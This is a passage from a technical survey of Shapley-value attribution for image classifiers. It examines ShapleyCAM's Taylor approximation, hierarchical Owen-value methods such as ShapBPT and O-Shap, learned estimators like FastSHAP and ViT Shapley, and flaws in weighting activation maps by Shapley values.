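A Taylor expansion is most reliable near the point where its derivatives are evaluated, which here is the full activations. Removing one of the 196 positions is a small change from that point. But the Shapley value also depends on coalitions missing half the positions and on the empty coalition, which is the farthest from the full activations.

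Cai took the idea from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which divides the effect of each training step among the training examples used in it. A single step changes the model only slightly, so the expansion has to be accurate only over a short distance. Accuracy is harder to achieve in ShapleyCAM, where the same kind of expansion has to predict the effect of reducing activations to zero.

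Suppose the score is 1 if all of $m$ positions are present and 0 if any is missing, and the head computes it by multiplying their activations, each of which is 1. By symmetry each position's Shapley value is $1/m$. Every first derivative is 1, and every second derivative between two different positions is also 1, so the expansion gives:

| Positions needed | Exact share | First order | Second order |
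|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | −3.50 |

Adding the second-order term to the expansion doesn't always improve the weights. With two positions, the second-order share equals the exact Shapley value. With three, it is zero for every position, which is still closer than the first-order share. With four, the two shares are equally far from the Shapley value. With five or more, the second-order share is further off than the first-order one, and it counts necessary evidence as evidence against the class.

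One run of the head on zeros can detect some of these failures, because it gives the true value of $U(0)$, the score of the empty coalition. The second-order shares add up to the full score minus the expansion's estimate of $U(0)$. If that estimate is far from the true value, the shares can't be right. Close agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because errors in individual shares can cancel.

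### What the correction leaves out in ReLU networks

ReLU causes a more basic problem. A network of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and fully connected layers is piecewise linear, meaning that around almost any point its logits are linear functions of the activations. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which measures interactions between input features, notes that all second derivatives of such a network are zero, so methods based on the Hessian detect no interactions in it.

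For the logit of a ReLU network, then, $Hx$ is zero and ShapleyCAM is the same as Grad-CAM. The maintainer of pytorch-grad-cam discovered this when ShapleyCAM produced exactly the Grad-CAM map in a test on a ResNet. Cai confirmed that this happens in a ResNet whichever layer the maps come from.

With ReST or a probability as the score, the Hessian isn't zero, because softmax is a smooth curve. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, uses the chain rule to show that in a ReLU network all the curvature comes from softmax, and that first derivatives of the logits are enough to compute it. The same reasoning gives a formula for ShapleyCAM's correction. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of the logit of class $k$, $z_k = g_k \cdot x$, and $\bar z = \sum_k p^k z_k$ for the average of the $z_k$ weighted by the class probabilities. For ReST,

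$$-\tfrac{1}{2} H x = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k p^k\, (z_k - \bar z)\; g_k$$

The correction is a weighted sum of ordinary logit gradients. If $E_k$ is the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $k$ before the final ReLU, the ShapleyCAM map is therefore

$$E_c^{\text{ReST}} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k p^k\,(z_k - \bar z)\,E_k$$

In a ReLU network, ShapleyCAM only mixes the first-order maps of the classes in new proportions. When the network is nearly certain of one class, $\bar z$ is almost equal to that class's $z_k$ and the other probabilities are close to zero, so the correction nearly disappears.

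For a ResNet just before average pooling, this is reasonable. The logit is exactly linear there, so the first-order shares of the logit are already correct, and only the log-probability needs correcting. The fur and ears example has a linear head of this kind, with "cat" at a probability of 0.95:

| Shares of the ReST score | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 4.05 | 2.09 |
| Second order | 4.12 | 2.23 |
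| Exact Shapley value | 4.23 | 2.42 |

The correction removes roughly 40% of the error in each share. Both errors were already small because the logit makes up most of the ReST score here.

The ReLUs in VGG16's head create interactions between positions that don't appear in the second derivatives. The first cat example has $y = \min(4, a + b) + c$ with $a = b = 4$ and $c = 2$. If each of the three maps is active at a different position, the exact shares of the logit are 2, 2 and 2. At the full activations, the gradient is 0 for both face positions and 1 for the tail, and the Hessian is zero, so the first-order and second-order expansions both give 0, 0 and 2. The expansion also puts the worth of the empty coalition at 4 instead of 0, an error that the check on zeros would reveal. DeepLIFT's shares for the same example were exact.

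Cai nevertheless cites VGG16 as a network where ShapleyCAM and Grad-CAM can look clearly different, and ShapleyCAM did score much better at the network's last convolutional layer. The second derivatives are an unlikely cause, because ShapleyCAM-H uses the same correction and scored almost the same as HiResCAM there. The software may be responsible. PyTorch's standard VGG16 applies its ReLU in place, which overwrites the layer's output. A program that keeps a reference to that output therefore gets the activations from after the ReLU, while one that copies it immediately keeps the negative values. This would change averaged methods such as Grad-CAM but not HiResCAM, whose gradients are zero wherever the ReLU removed a negative value.

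### Smoothing, smooth networks and attention

*Explaining Explanations* proposes replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function that closely follows it:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta u}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ gives a sharper bend. The network's outputs change little, and the second derivatives are no longer zero. But the curvature is concentrated near the bend, and the full activations may be far from it. In the cat example, the input to the ReLU is −4. With $\beta = 1$, each face position gets a second-order share of 0.35, although its exact share in the smoothed game is still 2. A sharper bend would bring the estimate closer to zero.

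*SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the network by averaging over random perturbations of its input, so even a bend some distance from that input can affect the result. It predicted logits near the original input better than a SoftPlus version of the network did. Neither paper is about estimating Shapley values for activation maps, so it is unclear how much either kind of smoothing would help ShapleyCAM.

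Some networks need no smoothing. EfficientNet uses SiLU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. If the maps come from before the last SiLU, even the logit has nonzero second derivatives. For maps from just before average pooling, however, only the pooling and a linear layer remain, so the logit's Hessian is zero again.

The image transformer Swin also has smooth functions in its inner layers, including the softmax in attention. Cai found that most of the tested methods, including ShapleyCAM, did no better than random weights for maps from inside Swin's last block, and suggested that polynomials may approximate attention poorly.

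Layer normalisation shows why a nonzero Hessian isn't enough. Suppose the maps come from just before Swin's final normalisation. This step rescales the channels at each position, so halving every activation at one position leaves the normalised values unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score therefore stays flat as a position's activations shrink towards zero and jumps only at the end, so every position's first-order share is zero. The flatness also means that $Hx = -g$, which makes the corrected weight $1.5g$. ShapleyCAM-H would produce the same blank map as HiResCAM, and ShapleyCAM would produce Grad-CAM's map multiplied by 1.5, a factor that rescaling removes. The exact shares generally aren't zero, since setting a position's activations to zero can change the score a lot.

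### Running times

Cai ran several methods with a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set:

| Method | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30 minutes | 0.036 seconds |
| ShapleyCAM | 40 minutes | 0.048 seconds |
| Score-CAM | over 32 hours | over 2.3 seconds |

ShapleyCAM's extra backward pass adds a third to Grad-CAM's time, but it is still at least 48 times faster than Score-CAM. Score-CAM is a slow baseline, though, because it reruns the whole network for each of 2,048 channels.

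Sampling coalitions of positions can require little computation. ResNet-50's last activation maps have only 49 positions, and one linear layer follows the pooling, so a single matrix multiplication gives each position's contribution to all 1,000 logits. Evaluating a coalition then only requires adding the contributions of the positions present and applying the softmax. A thousand random orders need 48,000 such sums, which is less arithmetic than one run of the network, and they estimate the Shapley values of ReST without any Taylor approximation. The expansion saves much more time when the head is slow to rerun, as in VGG16 or the inner layers of a transformer, but its shares are also least reliable for those heads.

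## Region hierarchies and learned estimators

When the players are image regions, evaluating each coalition requires running the whole network, so even a few thousand evaluations can take minutes. One way to reduce this time is to evaluate only coalitions that follow a grouping of the regions, so that the parts of a cat, for example, are mostly present or absent together. Another is to train a second network in advance to predict the regions' Shapley values for any image in a single pass.

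### The Owen value

The Owen value, introduced earlier, keeps each group of players together in the order of arrival. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and player $i$ belongs to group $T_j$, which has $t_j$ members. Then

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H}\ \sum_{S \subseteq T_j \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}} \cdot \frac{1}{t_j\binom{t_j-1}{|S|}}\,\big[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\big]$$

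where $H$ runs over all sets of groups other than $T_j$, and $Q_H$ contains all the members of the groups in $H$. The first fraction is the Shapley weight for a game between groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for a game inside $T_j$. Every other group is either complete or absent.

The Owen value satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. Symmetry holds only between members of the same group and between whole groups. In the cat game with a redundant pair, grouping A with C leaves four of the six orders. The shares become 3.5 for A, 3 for B and 1.5 for C, although A and B are interchangeable.

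### A tree of regions

Groups can contain smaller groups, down to single pixels. If every region $T$ splits into two halves, $T_1$ and $T_2$, each split is a game with two players. When the regions in $Q$ are already present, the first half gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(Q \cup T_1) - v(Q)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q \cup T_2)\big]$$

and the next level divides each of these two differences in the same way.

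For four regions in two pairs, this uses 12 of the 16 coalitions, leaving out the four that contain exactly one region from each pair. A balanced tree with $n$ regions takes $\tfrac{2}{3}(n^2 - 1)$ evaluations besides $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$. That is 170 for 16 regions, compared with 65,534 for exact Shapley values. The 512 channels of VGG16 would take about 175,000 runs of the head, or three minutes at a thousand runs a second, but someone would first have to arrange the channels in a tree.

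Computing shares for single pixels is still impractical, since a 224×224 image would take 1.7 billion evaluations. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP library therefore limits the number of evaluations. It starts with the whole image, repeatedly splits the region with the largest share, and divides the share of each unsplit region evenly among its pixels.

The shares add up to the full score even if the program stops early. The null-player axiom no longer holds for pixels, because a background pixel in the same unsplit region as an ear gets part of the ear's share. Linearity fails too, because the choice of splits depends on the score. A region that contains equally strong evidence for and against the class gets a share of zero, so the program may never split it.

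### Fixed grids and ShapBPT

A budget of 170 evaluations divides a balanced tree into only 16 regions, and 682 evaluations give 32. The first few cuts therefore decide how well the map can follow an object. The Partition Explainer halves each rectangle along its longer side, whatever the image shows. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use a binary partition tree instead, which engineers originally developed for the MPEG-7 multimedia standard. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

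$$(\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region. The method assumes that pixels of similar colour in a compact shape have similar Shapley values. In a test on 100 images, leaving out the colour term lowered the best overlap with the labelled object by 24%, and leaving out the perimeter lowered it by 4%.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. Their tasks included 574 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, 621 with a Swin transformer, 274 COCO photographs with an object detector, and 280 images of hazelnuts, some with defects. Averaged over all tasks, the colour-based tree overlapped better with the labelled objects and did better when pixels were added or deleted in order of importance. It beat most of the other methods with 100 evaluations. But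 on the ResNet-50, the fixed grid did slightly better at adding pixels to an empty image.

One task used an artificial classifier whose score is the fraction of the labelled object that is visible. This game is additive, so the Owen and Shapley values agree for every tree, and the only error comes from regions still unsplit when the budget ran out. The colour-based tree did best at every budget. Rashid and colleagues call this test fully unbiased, but an object's outline usually follows changes of colour, which favours a tree built from colour.

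Twenty graduate students also ranked four maps for each of four images. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME (which fits a simple model to the scores of masked images) in 10% and the fixed grid in 6%. Only ShapBPT's lead over the fixed grid was clearly significant. The students said they liked the crisp, uncluttered look of the ShapBPT maps, but people could prefer that look even in an unfaithful map.

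### O-Shap's condition on the hierarchy

A tree built from colour can still join unrelated regions. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, require the levels of the tree to be consistent. If the model recognises a dog in one segment, it must also recognise a dog in every larger segment that contains it. Rectangles can violate this condition, because enlarging a rectangle around a dog's face may add enough clutter to change the prediction.

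O-Shap finds small segments with an edge detector. It then shows the model each segment alone, with the average colour everywhere else, and merges adjacent segments that have similar scores. The proof that the resulting tree meets the condition assumes that a merged segment scores the average of its parts. This may not hold for a network, since two segments that each raise the score can cancel when both are visible. Scoring segments alone also misses evidence that counts only in combination. In the cat game, the tail alone scores zero, as does the background, so O-Shap could merge the two.

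O-Shap is not linear across classes because its tree depends on the score. "Cat" and "dog" can have different trees, so subtracting one map from the other no longer gives the map for the difference between their logits.

Zhou and colleagues also argue against the null-player axiom for images. They claim that a single pixel may add nothing to any coalition, because its neighbours carry the same information, even though the patch as a whole matters. This is impossible, because if no pixel in the patch ever changes the score, adding them one at a time never changes it either, so the patch has no effect.

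Their replacement axiom gives zero to every member of a group that adds nothing as a whole. They claim that the Owen value satisfies this axiom, but a group of two regions is a counterexample. Suppose the first region alone raises the score by 1, and the second only cancels that effect. The group as a whole adds nothing, but the Owen value gives ½ to the first region and −½ to the second.

On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, O-Shap's maps had a mean overlap of 0.338 with the labelled object, compared with 0.278 for ordinary SHAP. SHAP scored higher on a test with bounding boxes, 0.615 to 0.471. O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 3.7 for SHAP. The table of scores leaves out the fixed grid, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the tree. Neither O-Shap's tests nor ShapBPT's include the other method as a baseline.

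### Neighbours only

CONE-SHAP, from *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021), estimates Shapley values without a tree. It cuts each image into segments at three scales, 145 in all, and considers interactions only between neighbouring segments. Two segments are neighbours if they are adjacent or belong to the same concept, a cluster of segments that the network represents similarly. For each segment, the method draws five neighbours at random and computes the segment's Shapley value using only coalitions of those neighbours, while the rest of the image stays visible. This takes about 32 coalitions per segment, or 4,600 per image.

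Suppose A and B are neighbours in the cat game and C has no neighbours. A adds nothing when B is visible and 8 when B is hidden, so A gets the average, 4, and so does B. C gets 2, its effect on the full image. The shares add up to 10 instead of 8, so efficiency fails. If A and B weren't neighbours, the method would reduce to the removal rule and give both of them zero. Symmetry can also fail, because two interchangeable segments may have different neighbours. The null-player axiom always holds, and linearity holds as long as the sampled neighbours stay the same.

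Li and colleagues tested the ranking of concepts on 20 ImageNet classes with the network Inception-V3:

| Method | Accuracy after removing the top five concepts | Accuracy with only the top five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CONE-SHAP | 4.7% | 67.8% |
| Shapley values by random sampling | 5.9% | 63.4% |
| Removing one segment at a time | 8.4% | 61.4% |

These results support the ranking, but they don't show that CONE-SHAP's values are closer to the exact Shapley values than the sampled ones are.

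### An Owen sampler that restricts nothing

A November 2026 method has Owen's name in its title but does not use the Owen value. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from an earlier result of Owen's, from 1972, which writes the ordinary Shapley value as an integral:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is player $i$'s expected marginal contribution when each of the other players is present with probability $t$. The method estimates $g_i$ at 11 or 21 values of $t$ and integrates numerically over these estimates with Simpson's rule. At each $t$, it spreads its samples over coalition sizes using weights related to the leverage scores described earlier.

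The estimates satisfy the null-player axiom, but efficiency can fail even when the method evaluates every coalition, because it lists small sets of coalitions in full but weights them as if it had drawn them at random. In the cat game, the estimates are 3.62, 3.62 and 1.62, which add up to 8.87. Liu and colleagues accept the error because they need only the ranking of features.

On a 15-feature dataset on concrete strength, removing features in the method's order hurt a decision-tree model almost exactly as much as removing them in the order of their exact Shapley values. The method took 15 seconds, and the exact values took 12 minutes. All three test datasets are tabular, and a coalition's score is the accuracy of a model trained only on the features in that coalition, so the results don't show how accurate the method is on image regions.

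### The FastSHAP objective

All these methods start again with every new image. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an explainer network that takes an image $x$ and returns a share $\phi_i(x, c; \theta)$ for each region $i$ and class $c$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(v_{x,c}(S) - v_{x,c}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x, c; \theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

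while keeping each image's shares equal in total to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The coalitions $S$ follow KernelSHAP's probabilities. This is KernelSHAP's regression with one network for all images in place of a separate fit for each. Nobody has to compute exact Shapley values for training, because they are the shares that minimise the error for each image.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove a bound on the explainer's average error:

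$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2 H_{n-1}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}, \qquad H_{n-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$$

$\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. It is above zero whenever players interact, and in the cat game it is 6.4. For a real network $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown, so a user who sees a loss of 6.5 can't tell whether the explainer is nearly perfect or quite wrong.

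The later *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) removes parts of the training procedure that it describes as redundant and still gets accurate estimates on tabular and image data.

### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues applied the objective to vision transformers with 196 patches. To hide a patch, they set its attention values to a large negative number before the softmax in every attention layer, so the other patches receive almost no information from it. Most ways of hiding patches worked well when less than a quarter of the image was missing. When more was missing, an unmodified classifier's predictions drifted away from those it made for the full image.

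A surrogate model supplies $v(S)$. It is a copy of the classifier, fine-tuned to reproduce the original's full-image prediction from a random subset of patches. The explainer is another transformer, fine-tuned from an existing model because training one from scratch worked less well.

The explainer's estimates were as accurate as those from KernelSHAP with about 120,000 evaluations per image. In a deletion test on ten ImageNet classes, the area under the probability curve (lower is better) was 0.691 for ViT Shapley, 0.779 for the best competitor and 0.951 for a random ranking. On X-rays of bones and joints, it was 0.307 for ViT Shapley and 0.537 for the best competitor.

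### SALVAGE

A squared error treats a probability as an ordinary number, so the sum of an explainer's shares can imply a probability below 0 or above 1. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, avoid this by predicting a whole probability distribution. Their explainer returns two numbers for each patch and class, $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it is hidden. The predicted distribution for coalition $S$ is

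$$u(S) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i^+ + \sum_{i \notin S} \phi_i^-\Big)$$

Training minimises the difference between two distributions, $u(S)$ and the classifier's prediction, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The map shows $\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-$.

The second change is in how masks are chosen. Random masks often leave almost all predictions confident or almost all uncertain, so the explainer learns little about the rarer case. SALVAGE first draws the number of patches at random, then uses the explainer's current scores to choose the patches. Half of the masks keep the high-scoring patches and half hide them.

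Both changes weaken the link to the Shapley value. With two classes, the formula makes the log-odds of $u(S)$ a constant plus the sum of $\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-$ over the visible patches. If the classifier's log-odds add up this way, a perfect fit gives the Shapley values of the log-odds. This isn't guaranteed when patches interact, because KernelSHAP's theorem requires squared errors and its own sampling probabilities.

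The table gives the area under the probability curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first, so higher is better. RISE, the third method, averages random masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image.

| Method | ImageNette | Pets | Bone X-rays | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALVAGE | 51.3 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
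| ViT Shapley | 40.3 | 61.1 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| RISE | 22.9 | 63.7 | 56.5 | 20.7 |

When Naouar and colleagues tested the changes separately, fitting a distribution helped on three datasets and hurt slightly on the X-rays. The new masks clearly helped on ImageNette and the X-rays but made little difference on the other two.

### Explain Any Concept and the surrogate objection

Explain Any Concept, which Sun and colleagues published in 2023, uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to divide an image into segments such as a wheel or a dog's head. These segments are the players. For each image, the method then trains a small surrogate to imitate the classifier on masked versions of that image. The surrogate replaces the classifier's feature layers with a single linear layer and keeps the final classification layer, so it can score thousands of coalitions with little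 computation.

Rashid and colleagues point out that the segments can overlap and that the method never refines them. If the segmentation model misses a region that the classifier relies on, the Shapley values can't recover it.

A more general objection applies to every surrogate. Fan, Yang and Ma (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, argue that FastSHAP and ViT Shapley ultimately interpret the surrogate rather than the model. A surrogate can match the classifier on every complete image and still divide the score differently. Like other on-manifold methods, it can credit a feature that the classifier ignores. If every cat in the training images has a visible face and tail, a surrogate given only the tail learns to predict "cat", matching the classifier's output for the full image. The tail then gets half the score even if the classifier uses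 only the face.

The usual deletion tests can miss this. Covert and colleagues ran theirs on the surrogate, so their scores measure how well the explainer describes the surrogate. They also got similar results with a classifier originally trained with random masking. Such a classifier can score coalitions without a surrogate, which removes the objection, but most existing classifiers were not trained that way.

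### Classifiers that explain themselves

Fan and colleagues go further and merge the classifier with the explainer. Their network gives each patch a score $\Phi_i(x)$ for every class, and the logit is the sum of the patch scores. The shares therefore satisfy efficiency by construction, with an empty image worth zero. A second loss compares the full image with a masked copy $x_S$:

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \Phi_i(x_S) - \sum_{i \in S} \Phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

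The first sum is the logit for the masked image, $v(S)$, so this is the FastSHAP objective with the classifier as both the model being explained and the explainer. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a multiple of this loss. SASANet, an earlier network from *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2023), also learns to output the Shapley values of its own predictions.

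Fan and colleagues' transformer reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the standard version, and their ResNet-50 reached 76.3%, compared with 75.3%. The ResNet needed about 60% more computation than the standard version because it keeps a finer grid. In a test that removes important patches, the transformer's explanations scored 0.803, compared with 0.676 for ViT Shapley on a standard transformer.

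That comparison involves two different classifiers, and the new one may be easier to explain. The second loss reaches zero only if the patches don't interact at all. Training can therefore lower it by predicting the shares better or by making the classifier more additive, and the loss value doesn't show which happened. Training also produces a new classifier, so the method can't explain one that a hospital already uses.

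SALVAGE's explainer can also serve as a classifier by adding up its scores for the visible image. It classified 98.9% of the ImageNette images correctly, compared with 99.7% for the original classifier. On the pet images, it was right for 93.3%, compared with 95.9% for the original classifier.

### Paying once or paying per image

| Method | Work in advance | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | None | 100 to 1,000 evaluations in its tests |
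| CONE-SHAP | Clustering segments from each class | About 4,600 evaluations |
| KernelSHAP at ViT Shapley's accuracy | None | About 120,000 evaluations |
| ViT Shapley, SALVAGE | Fine-tuning a surrogate and training an explainer | One pass through the explainer |
| Fan and colleagues' classifier | Fine-tuning the classifier | Nothing beyond the prediction |

Naouar and colleagues trained their explainers for about 18,000 steps. If each step used 64 images with 32 masks each, training took 37 million masked images, as many as KernelSHAP would need to explain about 300 images at 120,000 evaluations each. A sampler that needed only 2,000 evaluations per image could explain about 18,000 images before it matched that total. Training an explainer therefore makes more sense for a hospital that explains every scan than for a researcher who wants to examine 50 mistakes. *Fast Explanations via Policy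 Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2024), which trains an explainer by reinforcement learning, also reports a large saving per image, with over 97% less inference time than traditional methods.

The learned methods are riskier on images unlike the training data. Naouar and colleagues warn that an explainer is not guaranteed to agree with its classifier, especially on such images. Covert and colleagues' bound covers only the average error over images like those in training. By contrast, estimates from random orders approach the exact values of the chosen game on any image as the sample grows.

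ViT Shapley adjusts its outputs to make them always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so checking efficiency doesn't reveal the problem either. On a scan from an unfamiliar machine, the total would be correct even if every individual share were wrong. A user would detect this by running Jung and Oh's check for LIFT-CAM, a comparison with sampled values, on some of the new images.

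## Combining the weights into a map

When the players are positions or image regions, their Shapley values already form a map, but channel weights still have to be turned into one. Jung and Oh do this in the usual way. They multiply each activation map by its weight, add the results, set negative cells to zero with ReLU, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The Shapley axioms apply to the weights, but the finished map is not guaranteed to keep the same properties.

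### From fair weights to a fair map

Jung and Oh's case for Shapley weights has four steps:

1. Apart from the final ReLU, the saliency map is a linear function of the activation maps.
2. It is therefore reasonable to explain the score with a function that is linear in the presence of the activation maps, $g(a') = \alpha_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k a'_k$, where $a'_k$ is 1 if map $k$ is present and 0 if it is absent.
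3. SHAP's properties single out the Shapley values as the coefficients $\alpha_k$.
4. The same coefficients should weight the activation maps.

The argument breaks down when it reuses the coefficients of one linear function in the other. In $g$, the coefficient multiplies a switch, so the coefficient must include everything channel $k$ adds to the score. In the saliency map, the coefficient multiplies the activations themselves, which may be large or small.

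Let $s_k = \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y)$ be the sum of an activation map and $w_k$ its weight. Removing channel $k$ lowers the saliency map's total by $w_k s_k$. For this drop to equal the channel's Shapley value $\phi_k$, the weight has to be $\phi_k / s_k$. The parallel between the two linear functions therefore supports a different weight from the one Jung and Oh use.

### Counting the activations twice

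Suppose a head averages each activation map over its four cells and then applies one linear layer without a bias. The maps are $A_1 = (8, 0, 0, 0)$ and $A_2 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, and their class weights are 1 and 3. The maps have means 2 and 1, so the logit is $1 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 5$. Because the head is linear, the Shapley values are exactly 2 and 3.

| Weights | Saliency map | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
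| Shapley values, 2 and 3 | (19, 3, 3, 3) | 28 | 7 |
| CAM's class weights, 1 and 3 | (11, 3, 3, 3) | 20 | 5 |
| Shapley values, each map first divided by its sum | (2.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) | 5 | 1.25 |

The mean of CAM's map is the logit. The map with Shapley weights has a mean of 7, which doesn't correspond to any quantity in the model. As in the earlier layer with two channels and two positions, the size of $A_1$ counts twice, once in its Shapley value and again in the map.

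This can change which cell looks most important. If $A_2$ is $(0, 0, 0, 4)$ instead, its mean is still 1 and the Shapley values are still 2 and 3. The last cell now contributes 3 of the logit of 5, and CAM's map, $(8, 0, 0, 12)$, is brightest there. But Shapley weights give $(16, 0, 0, 12)$, which is brightest in the first cell.

The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network such as VGG16, doubling a filter's weights and bias while halving the next layer's weights for that channel leaves every output unchanged. In the original example, this changes $A_1$ to $(16, 0, 0, 0)$ and its class weight to 0.5. The Shapley values and CAM's map stay the same, but the first cell of the map with Shapley weights rises from 19 to 35. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lists implementation invariance among the axioms proposed for saliency methods, which requires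 that two models with the same output for every input get the same explanation. Multiplying activation maps by their Shapley values violates this axiom, even when the same layer is used in both models.

Efficiency fails at this step because the map no longer adds up to the score. Symmetry also fails, because if $A_2$'s class weight were 2, both channels would have a Shapley value of 2 but would add 16 and 8 to the map's total. Two properties still hold. A null channel has a weight of zero and adds nothing, and subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map gives the map for the difference between the logits.

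### The repair and XGrad-CAM

Dividing each activation map by its own sum before weighting it restores efficiency and symmetry:

$$L(x,y) = \sum_k \phi_k\,\frac{A_k(x,y)}{s_k}$$

Each channel's fractions sum to 1 over the grid, so channel $k$ contributes exactly $\phi_k$ and the whole map sums to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

For the average-pooling head, the repaired Shapley-weighted map is CAM's 2015 map divided by the number of cells, which is also what Grad-CAM produces. On a ResNet's last layer, LIFT-CAM's map therefore differs from Grad-CAM's only because of the double counting.

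XGrad-CAM has a closely related weight. Fu and colleagues start from two requirements. Sensitivity asks that each weighted activation map add up to the drop in the logit when that channel is removed. Conservation asks that the whole saliency map add up to the logit. Both concern the total of a weighted map, not the weight alone, which avoids the double counting. The resulting weight is

$$w_k = \sum_{x,y} \frac{A_k(x,y)}{s_k}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}$$

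This is an average of the gradients in which strongly active cells count for more. It equals the sum of gradient times activation over the map, divided by $s_k$. On a linear head, that sum is the Shapley value, so XGrad-CAM produces exactly the repaired map.

On other heads the two requirements can conflict. In the cat game with a redundant pair, removing the channels one at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 2, but the full score is 8, and no map can have a total of both 2 and 8. Fu and colleagues minimise the sum of the violations, but here that sum is the same for channel totals of 0, 0 and 2 as for totals of 3, 3 and 2, so a map of the tail alone ties with one that also shows the face.

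To derive their weight, they prove that a ReLU network's logit equals the sum of gradient times activation, plus a term from the biases of later layers. They drop this term and another for the interactions between channels. On 1,000 images, both were small on average in the last spatial layers of five networks, including VGG16, but large in shallow layers. Even in the last layers, a dropped term can be large for a single image. In the first cat example, where the head caps the face's contribution, the bias term is 4 of the logit's 6 points, and XGrad-CAM shows only the tail. Dividing LIFT-CAM's weights by the maps' sums would keep the face, because DeepLIFT gives all three channels their exact shares.

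A channel that is inactive everywhere has a sum of zero, so Fu and colleagues' code adds one millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Layers whose activations can be negative pose a harder problem, because positive and negative cells may nearly cancel. The sum is then close to zero while the Shapley value is not, which makes the weight very large.

### Score and score per unit of activation

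The cosine table for VGG16 compared Shapley values, measured in score, with gradient weights, measured in score per unit of activation. This difference in units alone can make the similarity low. If $A_1$ in the example is ten times as bright, $(80, 0, 0, 0)$, the Shapley values are 20 and 3. Grad-CAM's weights are still in the ratio 1 to 3, so the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.45. This is about as low as Grad-CAM's figures in the table, even though Grad-CAM's map divides the logit correctly in this example.

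The published results suggest that a difference in units explains much of the gap between XGrad-CAM's weights and the Shapley values. If the dropped terms are as small as Fu and colleagues report, an XGrad-CAM weight multiplied by the sum of its map is close to the effect of removing the channel. Ablation-CAM measures that effect directly, and its weights were far closer to the Shapley values than XGrad-CAM's were. This is an inference from two separate experiments. Multiplying each XGrad-CAM weight by the sum of its map and recalculating the similarity to the Shapley values would test it.

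### A correct total in the wrong place

The repair corrects the size of each channel's contribution to the map, but not its location. It spreads the channel's Shapley value across positions in proportion to the activations, which is right for a head with average pooling because average pooling weights all positions equally.

Suppose instead that one channel has activations $(1, 1)$ and the head uses only the left cell, with a weight of 2. The channel's Shapley value is 2, and the repaired map is $(1, 1)$. The map assigns half of the score to the right cell, although that cell cannot affect the output. It therefore violates the null-player axiom for positions, even though the Shapley values satisfy the axiom for channels.

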